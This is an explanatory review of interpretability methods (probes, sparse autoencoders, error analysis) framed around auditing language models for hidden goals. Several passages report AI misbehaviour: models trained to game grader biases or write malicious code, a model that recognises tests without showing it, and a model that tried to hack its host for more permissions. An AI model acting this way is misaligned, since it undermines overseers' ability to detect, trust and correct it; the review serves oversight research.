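# Explaining What a Language Model Uses or Everything It Represents

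## What activations are and how researchers read them

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model between its input and its output. Most of this work concerns large language models. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists many times, and converts the final ones into predictions of the next piece of text. The lists in between are the model's activations. Anyone who runs the model can print them, but a person can't understand the raw numbers just by reading them. Developers don't choose what the numbers stand for; the model learns this through the training process they design.

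Activations contain information that people who oversee AI systems want to read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, gives examples: the part of speech of the current word, the length of a line in characters, the people and places in the text, emotional states such as desperation, and the recognition that a conversation is a test. The paper also examines two models that researchers had trained to misbehave. One had learned to cater to the biases of the automated graders that score models in training, and the researchers found the words "reward" and "bias" when they read its activations. The other was inclined to write malicious code, and they found "secretly" and "trick" in its activations.

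Suppose an auditor has a week to examine a new model. The model's activations encode the part of speech of every word, the length of every line, and perhaps a hidden aim. Should the auditor's tools explain all of this, or only the part that drives the model's behavior? Researchers disagree, and their answers affect which tools they build and how they grade them.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. As Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, this sequence of integers is the model's only "sensory" input. A model that wraps text at the right column does so without an image of the page. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, and sends these vectors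 through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions, so that the vector at the word "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The second, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works at each position separately and consists of many simple units called neurons. Nearly all current language models use some version of this design, which is called the transformer.

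Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the account of how the layers fit together that most of the field now uses. A layer does not overwrite the vector at a position. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in, so each position has a running total:

residual stream after layer *L* = embedding + output of layer 1 + … + output of layer *L*

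This total is the residual stream. Researchers describe layers as "reading" from it and "writing" to it, and after the last layer a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In this dispute, an activation is the value of the stream at one layer and one position. It contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and can contain tens of thousands in a large one. A 500-token page produces 48,000 activations in GPT-3, which is one reason a week is little time for the auditor.

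Because each layer adds its output to the stream, information stays there until a later layer subtracts it, and can remain after the model has finished using it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons subtract information (their output weights point roughly opposite to their input weights), but the architecture doesn't guarantee that this happens. An activation halfway up the stack may therefore hold information that earlier layers computed and no later layer uses.

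### Features and superposition

Usually, no single one of the thousands of numbers in an activation holds the line length. The coordinates of the residual stream have no special status, because an engineer could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So researchers look for features, which are directions in activation space that they interpret as standing for one property or concept. The distance an activation extends along a feature's direction measures how strongly the property is present. An old example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the one for "man", plus the one for "woman", is close to the one for "queen". In this view, an activation is a weighted sum, *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …, where each *W* is a feature's direction and each *x* is its strength at that moment.

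This picture is a hypothesis with known exceptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review by Bereska and Gavves (2024), cites models that represent the days of the week as a circle, which spans a plane rather than a single direction. Gurnee and colleagues found another exception in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents line length as a curve that twists through six dimensions.

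There is also a problem of room. A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, and text has far more than a few thousand properties worth tracking. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied how a network might cope. They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of feature strengths *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

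*h* = *Wx*,  *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

One experiment used a network with ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features were always active, it stored only the two most important. When the researchers made the features sparse, so that each was zero on most inputs, the network stored more than two, in directions that were no longer at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

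Sparsity keeps errors rare when a model represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, two features can share a single dimension, with one pointing up and the other down. If the first is active at 0.8 and the second is off, then *h* is 0.8, the two readouts are 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU changes the second to 0, which is correct. If both are active, at 0.8 and 0.5, then *h* is 0.3, the readouts after ReLU are 0.3 and 0, and both are wrong. But if each feature is active on one input in a hundred, independently of the other, both are active on only one input in ten thousand. Larger spaces have even more room, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

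Researchers dispute how much superposition occurs in real models. The toy-model paper called it "very unclear" what to generalize to real networks. Researchers had used superposition to explain why single neurons so often respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he labels a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that this explanation was wrong for the image model that made it famous. He blames flaws in the architecture and weak tools instead. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that around 90% of the neuron responses examined have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used individual neurons to steer models and detect harmful text. Each MLP neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so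 researchers don't have to train a tool to find its direction. The neurons they picked steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. If these results hold up, auditors will have less need for the trained dictionaries described below, but they will still have to decide how many of the neurons to explain.

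### Instruments for observing

A linear probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. A researcher picks a property, collects activations from texts where its value is known, and fits a weighted sum of each activation's numbers to predict that value. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a probe for the number of characters so far in the current line, using the residual stream of Claude 3.5 Haiku after layer 1, and it recovered 98.5% of the variation in the count (an R² of 0.985). Information that a probe can recover is called decodable. The close fit did not reveal the shape of the representation, because the probe had found a straight line through what was actually the six-dimensional curve. Bereska and Gavves state that probes in general show what information activations encode but not how the model uses it. A probe also finds only what someone thought to look for, so it is poorly suited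 to finding a goal that nobody has guessed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such guess. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list of strengths, *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions:

*ĥ* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

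Training penalizes the difference between *h* and *ĥ*. It also penalizes activity in *f*, so that only a few of the strengths are above zero at any one time, which is the sparsity in the name. The reason for this second penalty is superposition. If the model packs many rarely active features into few dimensions, a large dictionary that uses only a few entries at a time should be able to separate them. Researchers measure the quality of the reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

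Each dictionary entry is called a latent. To label one, a person or another model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and guesses what they share. The guess can be too narrow. As the blog Astral Codex Ten recounts, a latent that researchers took to mean "God" might turn out to activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Latents also don't have to match the model's own units one for one. Gurnee and colleagues used a close variant of the SAE with ten million entries and found ten latents that each cover a different range of line lengths. One is active at around 35 to 55 characters and another at around 45 to 65.

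### Instruments for intervening

Probes and SAEs read activations without changing them. To find out whether the model uses the information they detect, researchers edit the activation while the model is running and check whether the output changes. The line-length study includes two of the three standard edits.

Ablation removes a component. At one early layer, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the part of the activation that carries the character count and, for comparison, a random part with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, so the model uses the count to wrap lines.

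Patching replaces an activation with a value from elsewhere. The same researchers took a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, subtracted the average activation for that count, and added the average for a different count. They did this at three neighbouring early layers, on the last two tokens. Changing the activations only in the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

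Steering adds a direction to push the model towards something. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a pair of models, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of the activation at the line's end mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description so that it spoke of a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference Δ to the real one:

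*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the push relative to the length of *h*. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, although the steering worked only about half the time.

The result of an intervention can also contradict what a latent's label suggests. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic studied overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview, which had tried to hack the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active in these episodes. Suppressing them made the model more aggressive, although their labels suggested it would help. The blog attributes this to the latents feeding into reasoning of the form "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

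### What oversight needs from an explanation

Overseers want above all to find misaligned goals before they do damage. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists monitoring for signs of dangerous cognition and predicting how models will act in untested situations among the field's aims. It defines understanding a network's decision-making as knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal. This standard is demanding for an auditor, who will run the model on only a tiny share of its possible inputs.

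Overseers also want to check a model's stated reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is the easiest form of supervision, but it may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs in Claude Opus 4.6's activations that the model represented a situation as a test when its output gave no hint of this. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ablating the representations of being in a test sometimes brought out malicious tendencies that the test had otherwise missed.

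An explanation could serve any of these purposes whether it covers more or less of the activation. The two aims differ in how much of the activation an explanation should cover.

Under the full-coverage aim, an explanation should account for everything that activations contain, whether or not anyone has seen it affect the output. An explanation succeeds if the activation can be rebuilt from it. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a plain-language summary of the method behind the rabbit experiment, uses this standard.

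Under the functional aim, an explanation should account only for the structure that drives the model's behaviour. It succeeds if, over a stated set of inputs, intervening on the parts it includes changes what the model does and intervening on the parts it leaves out does not.

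## Variance explained and effect on behaviour as measures of importance

Researchers who want to explain everything a model represents usually report how closely a reconstruction *ĥ* matches the real activation *h*. Those who care about behaviour replace *h* with *ĥ* as the model runs and measure how much the output changes. The two scores often improve together, but a reconstruction can do almost perfectly on one and fail on the other.

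### Two kinds of score

The usual score for closeness is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the mean activation and E is an average over a sample of tokens. A reconstruction that does worse than always guessing the mean gets a negative FVE. Some papers instead report 1 − FVE, the fraction of variance unexplained.

Behavioural scores are computed by replacing the activations at one layer with their reconstruction *ĥ*. One such score compares the model's loss before and after the replacement. The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the standard method, which runs the model three times: with the original activations, with the reconstructions,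 and with zeros in place of the activations.

loss recovered = (*L*zero − *L*reconstructed) / (*L*zero − *L*original)

This score is generous because its baseline replaces the residual stream with zeros, which wrecks the model. Suppose the loss is normally 2 nats and rises to 12 with zeros. A reconstruction that raises it to 2.2 recovers 98%, although 0.2 nats can mean a large loss of ability. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It scored 98.2%, but when its reconstructions were patched into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

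The other common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's predictions *p* and the patched model's predictions *q*:

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*t*) log [*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*)], summed over every possible next token *t*

The loss depends only on the probability given to the token that came next, so chance improvements in some places can offset damage in others. KL divergence avoids this because it is never negative and is zero only where the two sets of predictions are identical. But both scores are averages, usually over ordinary text. If a reconstruction leaves out something that matters on one token in ten thousand and this raises the loss there by 5 nats, the average loss rises by only 0.0005 nats, which an auditor looking for a rare behaviour would not notice.

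### How each aim weights an error

Write *e* = *h* − *ĥ* for the error. The plain squared error inside FVE is *e*ᵀ*e*, which treats a unit of error the same in every direction. To find the effect on behaviour, let *J* be the derivative of the outputs with respect to the activation: a matrix that gives the change in each output per unit change in each coordinate. A small error *e* then changes the outputs by about *Je*, and the squared size of that change is *e*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Je*. Averaging *J*ᵀ*J* over inputs gives a single matrix *M* and a second way to measure the same error:

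plain error = (*h* − *ĥ*)ᵀ(*h* − *ĥ*)

behaviour-weighted error = (*h* − *ĥ*)ᵀ*M*(*h* − *ĥ*), with *M* = E[*J*ᵀ*J*]

*M* gives each direction a weight according to how strongly the outputs respond, on average, to a step along it. (Averaging it separately from the errors assumes that the errors aren't systematically larger on the inputs where the model is most sensitive.)

Variance explained and effect on behaviour can rank two explanations in opposite order, as a made-up activation with two coordinates shows. Let *a* and *b* be independent with mean zero, *a* with variance 99 and *b* with variance 1, and let the model's output be 10*b*. An explanation that keeps only *a* has an average squared error of 1 out of a total variance of 100, so its FVE is 0.99, but it sets *b* to zero, so the output is always 0. An explanation that keeps only *b* has an FVE of 0.01 and reproduces the output exactly.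 Here *J* = (0, 10), so *M* gives *a* a weight of 0 and *b* a weight of 100. The behaviour-weighted error is 100 for the first explanation, which is the entire variance of the output, and 0 for the second.

*M* depends first on the inputs that go into the average, so researchers can't compute it once for a model and settle what matters. A direction that matters only in medical text gets zero weight if the sample contains no medical text. A weight of zero therefore doesn't show whether the model never uses the information or uses it only on inputs outside the sample.

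It also depends on which output the researcher picks. Suppose *J* describes the model's raw scores for each token. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, yet *M* counts it as an effect. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, instead used the predicted distribution itself. They showed that a small change δ*h* in the activation produces

KL ≈ ½ δ*h*ᵀ*G*δ*h*, with *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*

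where *J* now leads to the model's final-layer activation and *H* measures how sensitive the prediction is to changes there. So KL divergence is, for small errors, a behaviour-weighted error with *G* in the place of *M*. In GPT-2 Small the weights in *G* fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, which makes plain error a poor substitute. Neither choice of output covers a decision that an AI agent works out over hundreds of tokens.

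Finally, *J* describes very small changes, but reconstruction errors aren't always small. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies activation plateaus, where models barely react to small perturbations of ordinary activations. On a plateau *J* is close to zero, so *M* gives little weight to a direction even if a larger perturbation along it would change the output.

### Variance and importance in trained networks

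The two-coordinate example is extreme, and the measures can agree well within one family of tools. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs that differed only in dictionary size, with the number of active latents fixed, and found that squared error and KL divergence were related by a clean power law. A developer choosing between two sizes of the same SAE can probably rely on FVE. The relationship did not hold in some other comparisons, such as when they changed the number of active latents after training.

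There is less reason to trust variance as a guide to which *features* matter. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classifies each input in two independent ways, one based on an easy, linear feature and the other on a hard, highly nonlinear one. The network got both classifications right on inputs it had never seen. In its second-to-last layer, which feeds the same kind of linear readout for each feature, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The experiment comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which defines a feature's computational role as its contribution to the desired output once the network has computed the feature's value. By that definition, the two features had the same role.

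The gap arises partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features they learn first account for more of the variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms that aren't linear transformations of one another, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in transformers, as well as a bias towards features that are common in the training data. These biases should worry anyone looking for a hidden goal, which may well be both rare and complicated.

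Perhaps researchers should rank directions by their effect on the output and drop the weak ones. In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) tried a version of this on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 2,304-dimensional activations. They estimated the average derivative of the final layer with respect to an earlier one and ranked directions by how strongly this derivative transmits them. They kept the strongest 1,536 directions, which they call live, and discarded the 768 quiet ones. After the cut, probes that used only a few coordinates did better on one benchmark and about as well on another.

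With the quiet third dropped, the model's loss recovered was 95% at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. An ordinary version of the SAE, with 40 active latents and access to every direction, recovered 98% and 97% at the same layers, although it explained only 91% and 86% of the variance. Discarding the quiet directions therefore increased the model's loss more than the SAE's errors did. Loss recovered rose from 89–94% to 99% when SAEs were trained on the live part alone and the exact quiet part was then added back.

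Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues suggest that a quiet direction may matter in specific contexts or at intermediate layers. Their method could easily miss such a direction because it averages *J* rather than *J*ᵀ*J*. If a direction raises an output in one context and lowers it in another, the two effects cancel in the average of *J*, whereas *J*ᵀ*J* squares them, so they add up.

### Counting latents and counting dimensions

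*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) tests whether a bigger dictionary, which explains more variance, also finds more of what drives the output. It compares seven SAEs, all trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and all with about the same average number of active latents per token. The smallest has 16,384 latents and the largest has 1,048,576, which is 64 times as many. On 200 prompts, Sarkar and Deka counted the latents that fire, meaning those active on more than one token in ten thousand, and the latents they consider causally active. To identify the second group, they estimated how much each latent affects the predictions. They multiplied its activation by the gradient of the output change with respect to that activation, then averaged the magnitude of the result over inputs.

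| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6-fold |
| Causally active | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35-fold |

On these numbers, someone who labels every latent in the largest dictionary will spend nearly all of that time on latents with little individual effect. That would be a strong practical argument for the functional aim, but the numbers depend on the threshold for "causally active", which Sarkar and Deka set at the 98th percentile of scores in the smallest SAE. The count of 328 is therefore 2% of that SAE's 16,384 latents by construction, and the figure of roughly 98% inert among firing latents follows almost directly. "Inert" means below the cutoff, which is a weaker claim than having no measurable effect. They also found exactly 328 causally active latents in the larger Gemma-2-9B, but they acknowledge that they had reset the threshold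 to the same percentile.

The 4.35-fold growth doesn't follow from the percentile, because they held the threshold fixed as the dictionaries grew. It does depend on where the threshold sits. At a tenth of the chosen value the causally active latents grew 21-fold, faster than the firing ones, and at three tenths they grew 12-fold. The result failed the robustness test that Sarkar and Deka had registered in advance, which they report openly; they argue that signal and noise are no longer separable at such low thresholds. (An appendix describes another sweep, starting at a quarter of the threshold, in which growth stays between 4.0 and 4.7. It is hard to see how both can be right.)

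Averaging over inputs also lowers the scores of latents that fire rarely. If 15.6 times as many latents share the same number of activations per token, each one fires about a sixteenth as often, and its average score falls in proportion, even if it matters just as much when it fires. This alone would produce some of the gap between the two growth rates.

Sarkar and Deka also wanted a number that belongs to the layer and not to any dictionary. They define a layer's causal dimensionality as the effective rank of *M*:

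κ = exp(−Σ *λ*ᵢ ln *λ*ᵢ)

where *λ*ᵢ is the share of the total weight that falls on the *i*-th independent direction of *M*. If *n* directions have equal weight and the rest have none, κ is *n*. In the two-coordinate example it is 1. Computing *M* exactly for Gemma-2-2B would take about 2,300 backward passes per input, so they fitted a levelling-off curve to the counts of causally active latents and took its ceiling, about 1,990, as their estimate. That is 0.86 of the 2,304 dimensions.

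This estimate is very imprecise. The main fit uses four dictionary sizes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 4,225; a second method gives 545 to 5,130. Both ranges extend far beyond 2,304, the largest possible value. Sarkar and Deka trust the ratio more because a different curve gives 0.77, but that curve uses largely the same few points. The scores used in the fit are also approximations. They matched the results of patching latents fairly closely (a rank correlation of 0.84), but matched the results of setting latents to zero much less closely (0.36).

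The two headline claims, that most latents do little and that most dimensions matter, are compatible because there are far more latents than dimensions. In a plane with 200 latents, for example, two that aren't parallel make up 1% of the latents but span both dimensions. The largest SAE has 249,566 firing latents in a space of 2,304 dimensions, or about 108 per dimension. Its 1,427 causally active latents are under 1% of those that fire, but if they are linearly independent, they can span 1,427 dimensions, or 62% of the space.

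Weak effects can also add up. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compares one-time disturbances of narrow, specially chosen subspaces with disturbances of the remainder, which is nearly the whole residual stream. Disturbing the remainder moved the next-token predictions 50 to 1,000 times as much, through the combined effect of thousands of small changes. An explanation that discards every component with a small individual effect could therefore omit much of what affects the predictions.

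Other researchers report much lower counts of the dimensions that matter. Wang and colleagues computed *G* separately for each input to GPT-2 Small and found a median effective rank of 2–17% of the dimensions, depending on the layer. The figure for *M* can still be high if each input makes the model sensitive in a few directions and those directions differ between inputs, because the average then spreads over many. The count also changes with depth. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) multiplied together the derivatives of every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and got an effective rank of about 7 out of 4,096, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Effective rank gives weak directions very little weight, so a figure of 7 doesn't establish that the other 4,089 have no effect.

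### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

Real models contain something close to the two-coordinate example. At a few token positions, often the first, a few coordinates of the residual stream take enormous values, which researchers call massive activations. Early layers write these values, which cause later layers to attend to those positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that a single direction, the first principal component, held 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers.

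An SAE can reach a high FVE by getting this one direction right. Let *w* be the direction's share of the variance. The overall unexplained fraction is *w* times the unexplained fraction along the direction, plus (1 − *w*) times the unexplained fraction everywhere else. The SAEs reproduced the dominant direction almost exactly, so the first term is close to zero, and the unexplained fraction everywhere else is about 1/(1 − *w*) times the overall one. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, that factor is about 890. Its SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. The measurements below are from Delisle and Tan and include the rise in loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

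| Model | Variance in top direction | FVE | FVE outside it | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.67 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.86 | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.74 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.79 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.933 | 0.78 | 0.080 |

Of these five models, Qwen has the highest FVE but also the largest rise in loss, while Gemma-2-9B has the lowest FVE and the smallest rise. The comparison is rough because the models differ in other ways, but one could not have predicted the last column from the FVE.

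Unlike coordinate *a* in the example, the dominant direction does affect the model's behaviour. In Qwen, removing only what the 50 top-ranked latents contribute along this direction raised the loss by 4.4 nats. But a single number per token describes it, and supplying that number is enough for an SAE to explain 99.9% of the variance.

The SAEs also use more latents than they need to reconstruct the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan mostly used a type of SAE that limits how many latents are active at once but not how large their activations are. Its training objective doesn't favour one latent that points along the dominant direction over several that point partly along it and partly sideways, as long as the sideways parts cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) add up to (2, 0). There are infinitely many such combinations, and each training run arrives at a different one. On tokens with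 massive activations, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents in this way.

This distorts the behavioural measure too. A common way to rank latents is to delete each one from the reconstruction and see how much the loss rises. Deleting (1, −1) from the pair above leaves (1, 1), which has a sideways error that was never in the model's activation. The loss jumps, so the latent looks important. When Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top-ranked latents in four models, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage. In GPT-2, the ranking had mostly selected accidents of training. On average, 47 of the 50 top-ranked latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

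To fix this, they subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the direction back before patching. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The increase in loss shrank by 44% for Qwen, but by about 10% or less for most other models. For an existing SAE, it is enough to drop from the ranking any latents that partly follow the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan tested this by editing five latents chosen from the top 50 to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". The edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but with the filtered ranking it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

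The two Gemma models didn't have the ranking problem, and many published SAEs largely avoid the inflated FVE because their developers rescaled the activations or left out the extreme ones. When Delisle and Tan included every token for Qwen Scope, a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, the error outside the dominant direction was typically about 99 times the overall error. Once they excluded the roughly 0.8% of activations of extreme size, the two errors were nearly equal.

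## The part of activations that current tools leave unexplained

Even a good sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct part of nearly every activation. When Delisle and Tan handled the dominant direction separately, the reconstruction error in the other directions fell by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

Interpretability researchers often call whatever a tool misses "dark matter". An auditor who relies on the tool needs to know whether the dark matter could include a hidden goal. That depends on what the dark matter is, and researchers use the term for at least three things.

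### Missing features, error vectors and error nodes

Chris Olah, writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), used the term "dark matter" for features that no dictionary has found. Olah's team had found 13 million features with an SAE, including some for neighborhoods of San Francisco. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah guessed that each neighborhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Most would be extremely rare in the training text. Olah thought researchers may never find features below some level of rarity unless dictionaries become far more efficient.

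*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" to mean the error vector *e*, the part of each token's activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Researchers can compute *e*, look for patterns in it and put it back into the model, whereas they can't examine features that nobody has found.

To trace how a model arrives at a particular output, researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influence which others. They add an error node at each layer and token position for whatever the latents fail to capture. As the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, such a graph can reproduce the model exactly on its prompt because the error nodes make up any difference. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the latents explain much.

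We can't tell from the size of the error vector whether an SAE is missing features. An SAE could miss thousands of very rare features and still have a small error and a high FVE, while an SAE whose dictionary contains every feature can leave a large error if it gets their strengths wrong.

### The linear and nonlinear parts of the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark investigated whether the error has structure. They used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

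They first tried to predict the size of the error from the activation *h*, by looking for a single vector *a* such that *a*ᵀ*h* comes close to ‖*e*‖², the squared length of the error. The best such vector accounted for 70–95% of the variation in ‖*e*‖² across most models, layers and SAEs, and for over 90% in many cases. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation size, did much worse except in the first few layers.

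Next they predicted the error vector itself, using a matrix *B* chosen to make *Bh* as close as possible to *e*. This recovered about half of the error in their main example, and between 15% and 72% elsewhere. They could then split any error into two parts:

*e* = *Bh* + (*e* − *Bh*)

They call *Bh* the linear error and *e* − *Bh* the nonlinear error.

To see why the split might be informative, suppose an activation is a sum of three features in perpendicular directions and the SAE has learned only two. The error is then the third feature's contribution. A matrix can extract it by projecting *h* onto the third direction, so the error is entirely linear. Now suppose the SAE has learned all three but misses the third when it is weak. At strength 0.3 the error is 0.3, and at strength 2 it is 0. No fixed multiple of the strength gives both errors, so at least some of the error is nonlinear.

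Engels and colleagues generalized this into a model of the error:

error = features not yet learned + dense signals + mistakes the SAE introduces

A dense signal is anything that doesn't fit into a few directions, such as random noise or a property that the network represents nonlinearly. On their account, the linear error is mostly unlearned features and dense signals, while the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes.

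Several results fit this account. Larger dictionaries left less linear error, as one would expect if they were learning some of the missing features. At the middle layers studied, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as long as the number of active latents did, though at other layers it seemed to fall a little. A new SAE trained on the linear part of one SAE's error failed to explain 54% of the variance, compared with 59% for one trained on the nonlinear part. The latents from the linear part were also about five percentage points more interpretable on an automated test. Both differences are small for two parts that supposedly have different origins.

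Engels and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data. They treated SAE reconstructions as the true activations and added known amounts of noise, either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the two amounts correlated with the true values at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the activations from random vectors, so it depends on assumptions about how real features are arranged.

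One experiment casts doubt on the idea that the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's mistakes. When researchers kept the dictionary but chose the active latents with a slower, more accurate search, total error fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear part barely changed. Bad choices of latents therefore can't account for much of it. The dictionary's directions may be slightly wrong, or the activation may contain something that no sparse sum of directions captures.

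Larger SAEs also tend to have high error on the same text as smaller ones. For pairs of SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, multiplying the smaller one's error on each token by a single constant predicted most of the variation in the larger one's error. The prediction weakened as the difference in size grew, but stayed good. Developers can therefore use a smaller SAE to find passages that a larger one is likely to explain poorly. For an auditor, this means that adding a larger SAE may not help much with the text that the first one explained poorly.

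### Whether larger dictionaries remove the error

In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted an equation to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4. For a dictionary of *n* latents with *k* active at a time, it has the form

unexplained fraction = *c*(*k*) · *n*^(−*α*(*k*)) + *floor*(*k*)

The first term shrinks toward zero as the dictionary size *n* grows, but the floor stays the same. With the constants that Gao and colleagues fitted, the floor is about 20% of the variance with 32 active latents and 16% with 512. They hadn't expected a floor, and suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, and in the extreme case unstructured noise.

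The floor can't apply to dictionaries of unlimited size. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct every activation with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each possible activation. Such an SAE would have no error, but it wouldn't explain anything. The practical question is whether the error levels off at sizes people can train.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) offer the broadest evidence so far, from 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They think the answer depends on the shape of the activations. The activations at a layer lie roughly on a surface, which has an intrinsic dimension (how many independent ways there are to move along it) and a curvature (how quickly it bends). An SAE sums a few fixed directions, which can only produce flat pieces, so it approximates a curved surface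 much as flat tiles approximate a dome, with gaps that shrink as the tiles get smaller.

The improvement from a wider dictionary varies with this geometry. Zaher and colleagues predicted the rate of improvement at held-out layers from intrinsic dimension and curvature alone, with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Depth in the network was a worse predictor.

Dimension and curvature tend to rise together in real models, so the researchers also built 150 artificial surfaces on which the two varied independently. Among surfaces of dimension seven or more, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast dictionaries improved as they widened, and curvature for 9%. Curvature better predicted the error that remained at the largest width, at 51% against 23% for dimension. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat surfaces almost without error.

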